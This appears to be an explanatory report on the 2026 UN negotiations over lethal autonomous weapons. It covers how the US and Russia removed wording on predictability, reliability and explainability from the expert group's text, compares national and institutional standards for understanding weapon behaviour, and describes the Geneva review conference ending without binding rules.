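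According to a United Nations transcript, the group's chair later told delegates that it had finished its work on 4 September and adopted its report by consensus. IANS, citing the Washington Post and Human Rights Watch, reports that American and Russian diplomats spent nearly 15 hours on the last day revising the text. They removed requirements that weapons behave in a "predictable" and "reliable" way and that people review targets identified by AI. The final text also no longer refers to explainability or traceability, but it still treats human judgement and control as necessary for complying with the law. Turkey said it does not read this as requiring constant, direct control, according to a United Nations transcript.

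| Rule or proposal | Knowledge of behaviour | Anything more |
|---|---|---|
| Existing law of war | Enough to foresee what an attack will hit and whom it may harm | Nothing explicit |
| Directive 3000.09 | How the weapon functions, what it can do and where its limits are | Relevant personnel can explain the technology and data |
| NSPM-11 | Reliable performance, and training on what AI can and cannot do | An ability to shape the system's internal behaviour |
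| Red Cross | People can understand and predict the effects | People can explain the effects |
| Britain | Relevant people understand the outputs | They also understand the system, to an appropriate degree |
| UN drafts before the final revision | Predictable and reliable weapons, and functional understanding for users | Explainability and traceability |
| UN text of September 2026 | Human judgement and control, without the words "predictable" and "reliable" | No reference to explainability or traceability |

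Dropping explainability is easier to justify than dropping predictability, because nobody can plan a lawful attack without some ability to predict what the weapon will hit. Existing law still implies that commanders have this duty, but the deletion removes an explicit standard that other governments could have used to challenge a particular weapon.

The text is not binding. At the convention's review conference in Geneva, which ended early on 21 November, about 100 countries supported adopting binding rules fairly soon. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposed approach, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. Seven countries, including Brazil and Austria, had asked for formal treaty negotiations, but the convention works by consensus, so any of its 128 parties can block a decision.

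News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) reports that the compromise gives the expert group two more years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be legally binding. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible. The Red Cross called it a missed opportunity and pointed out that 163 states had backed negotiations in a UN General Assembly committee a month earlier.
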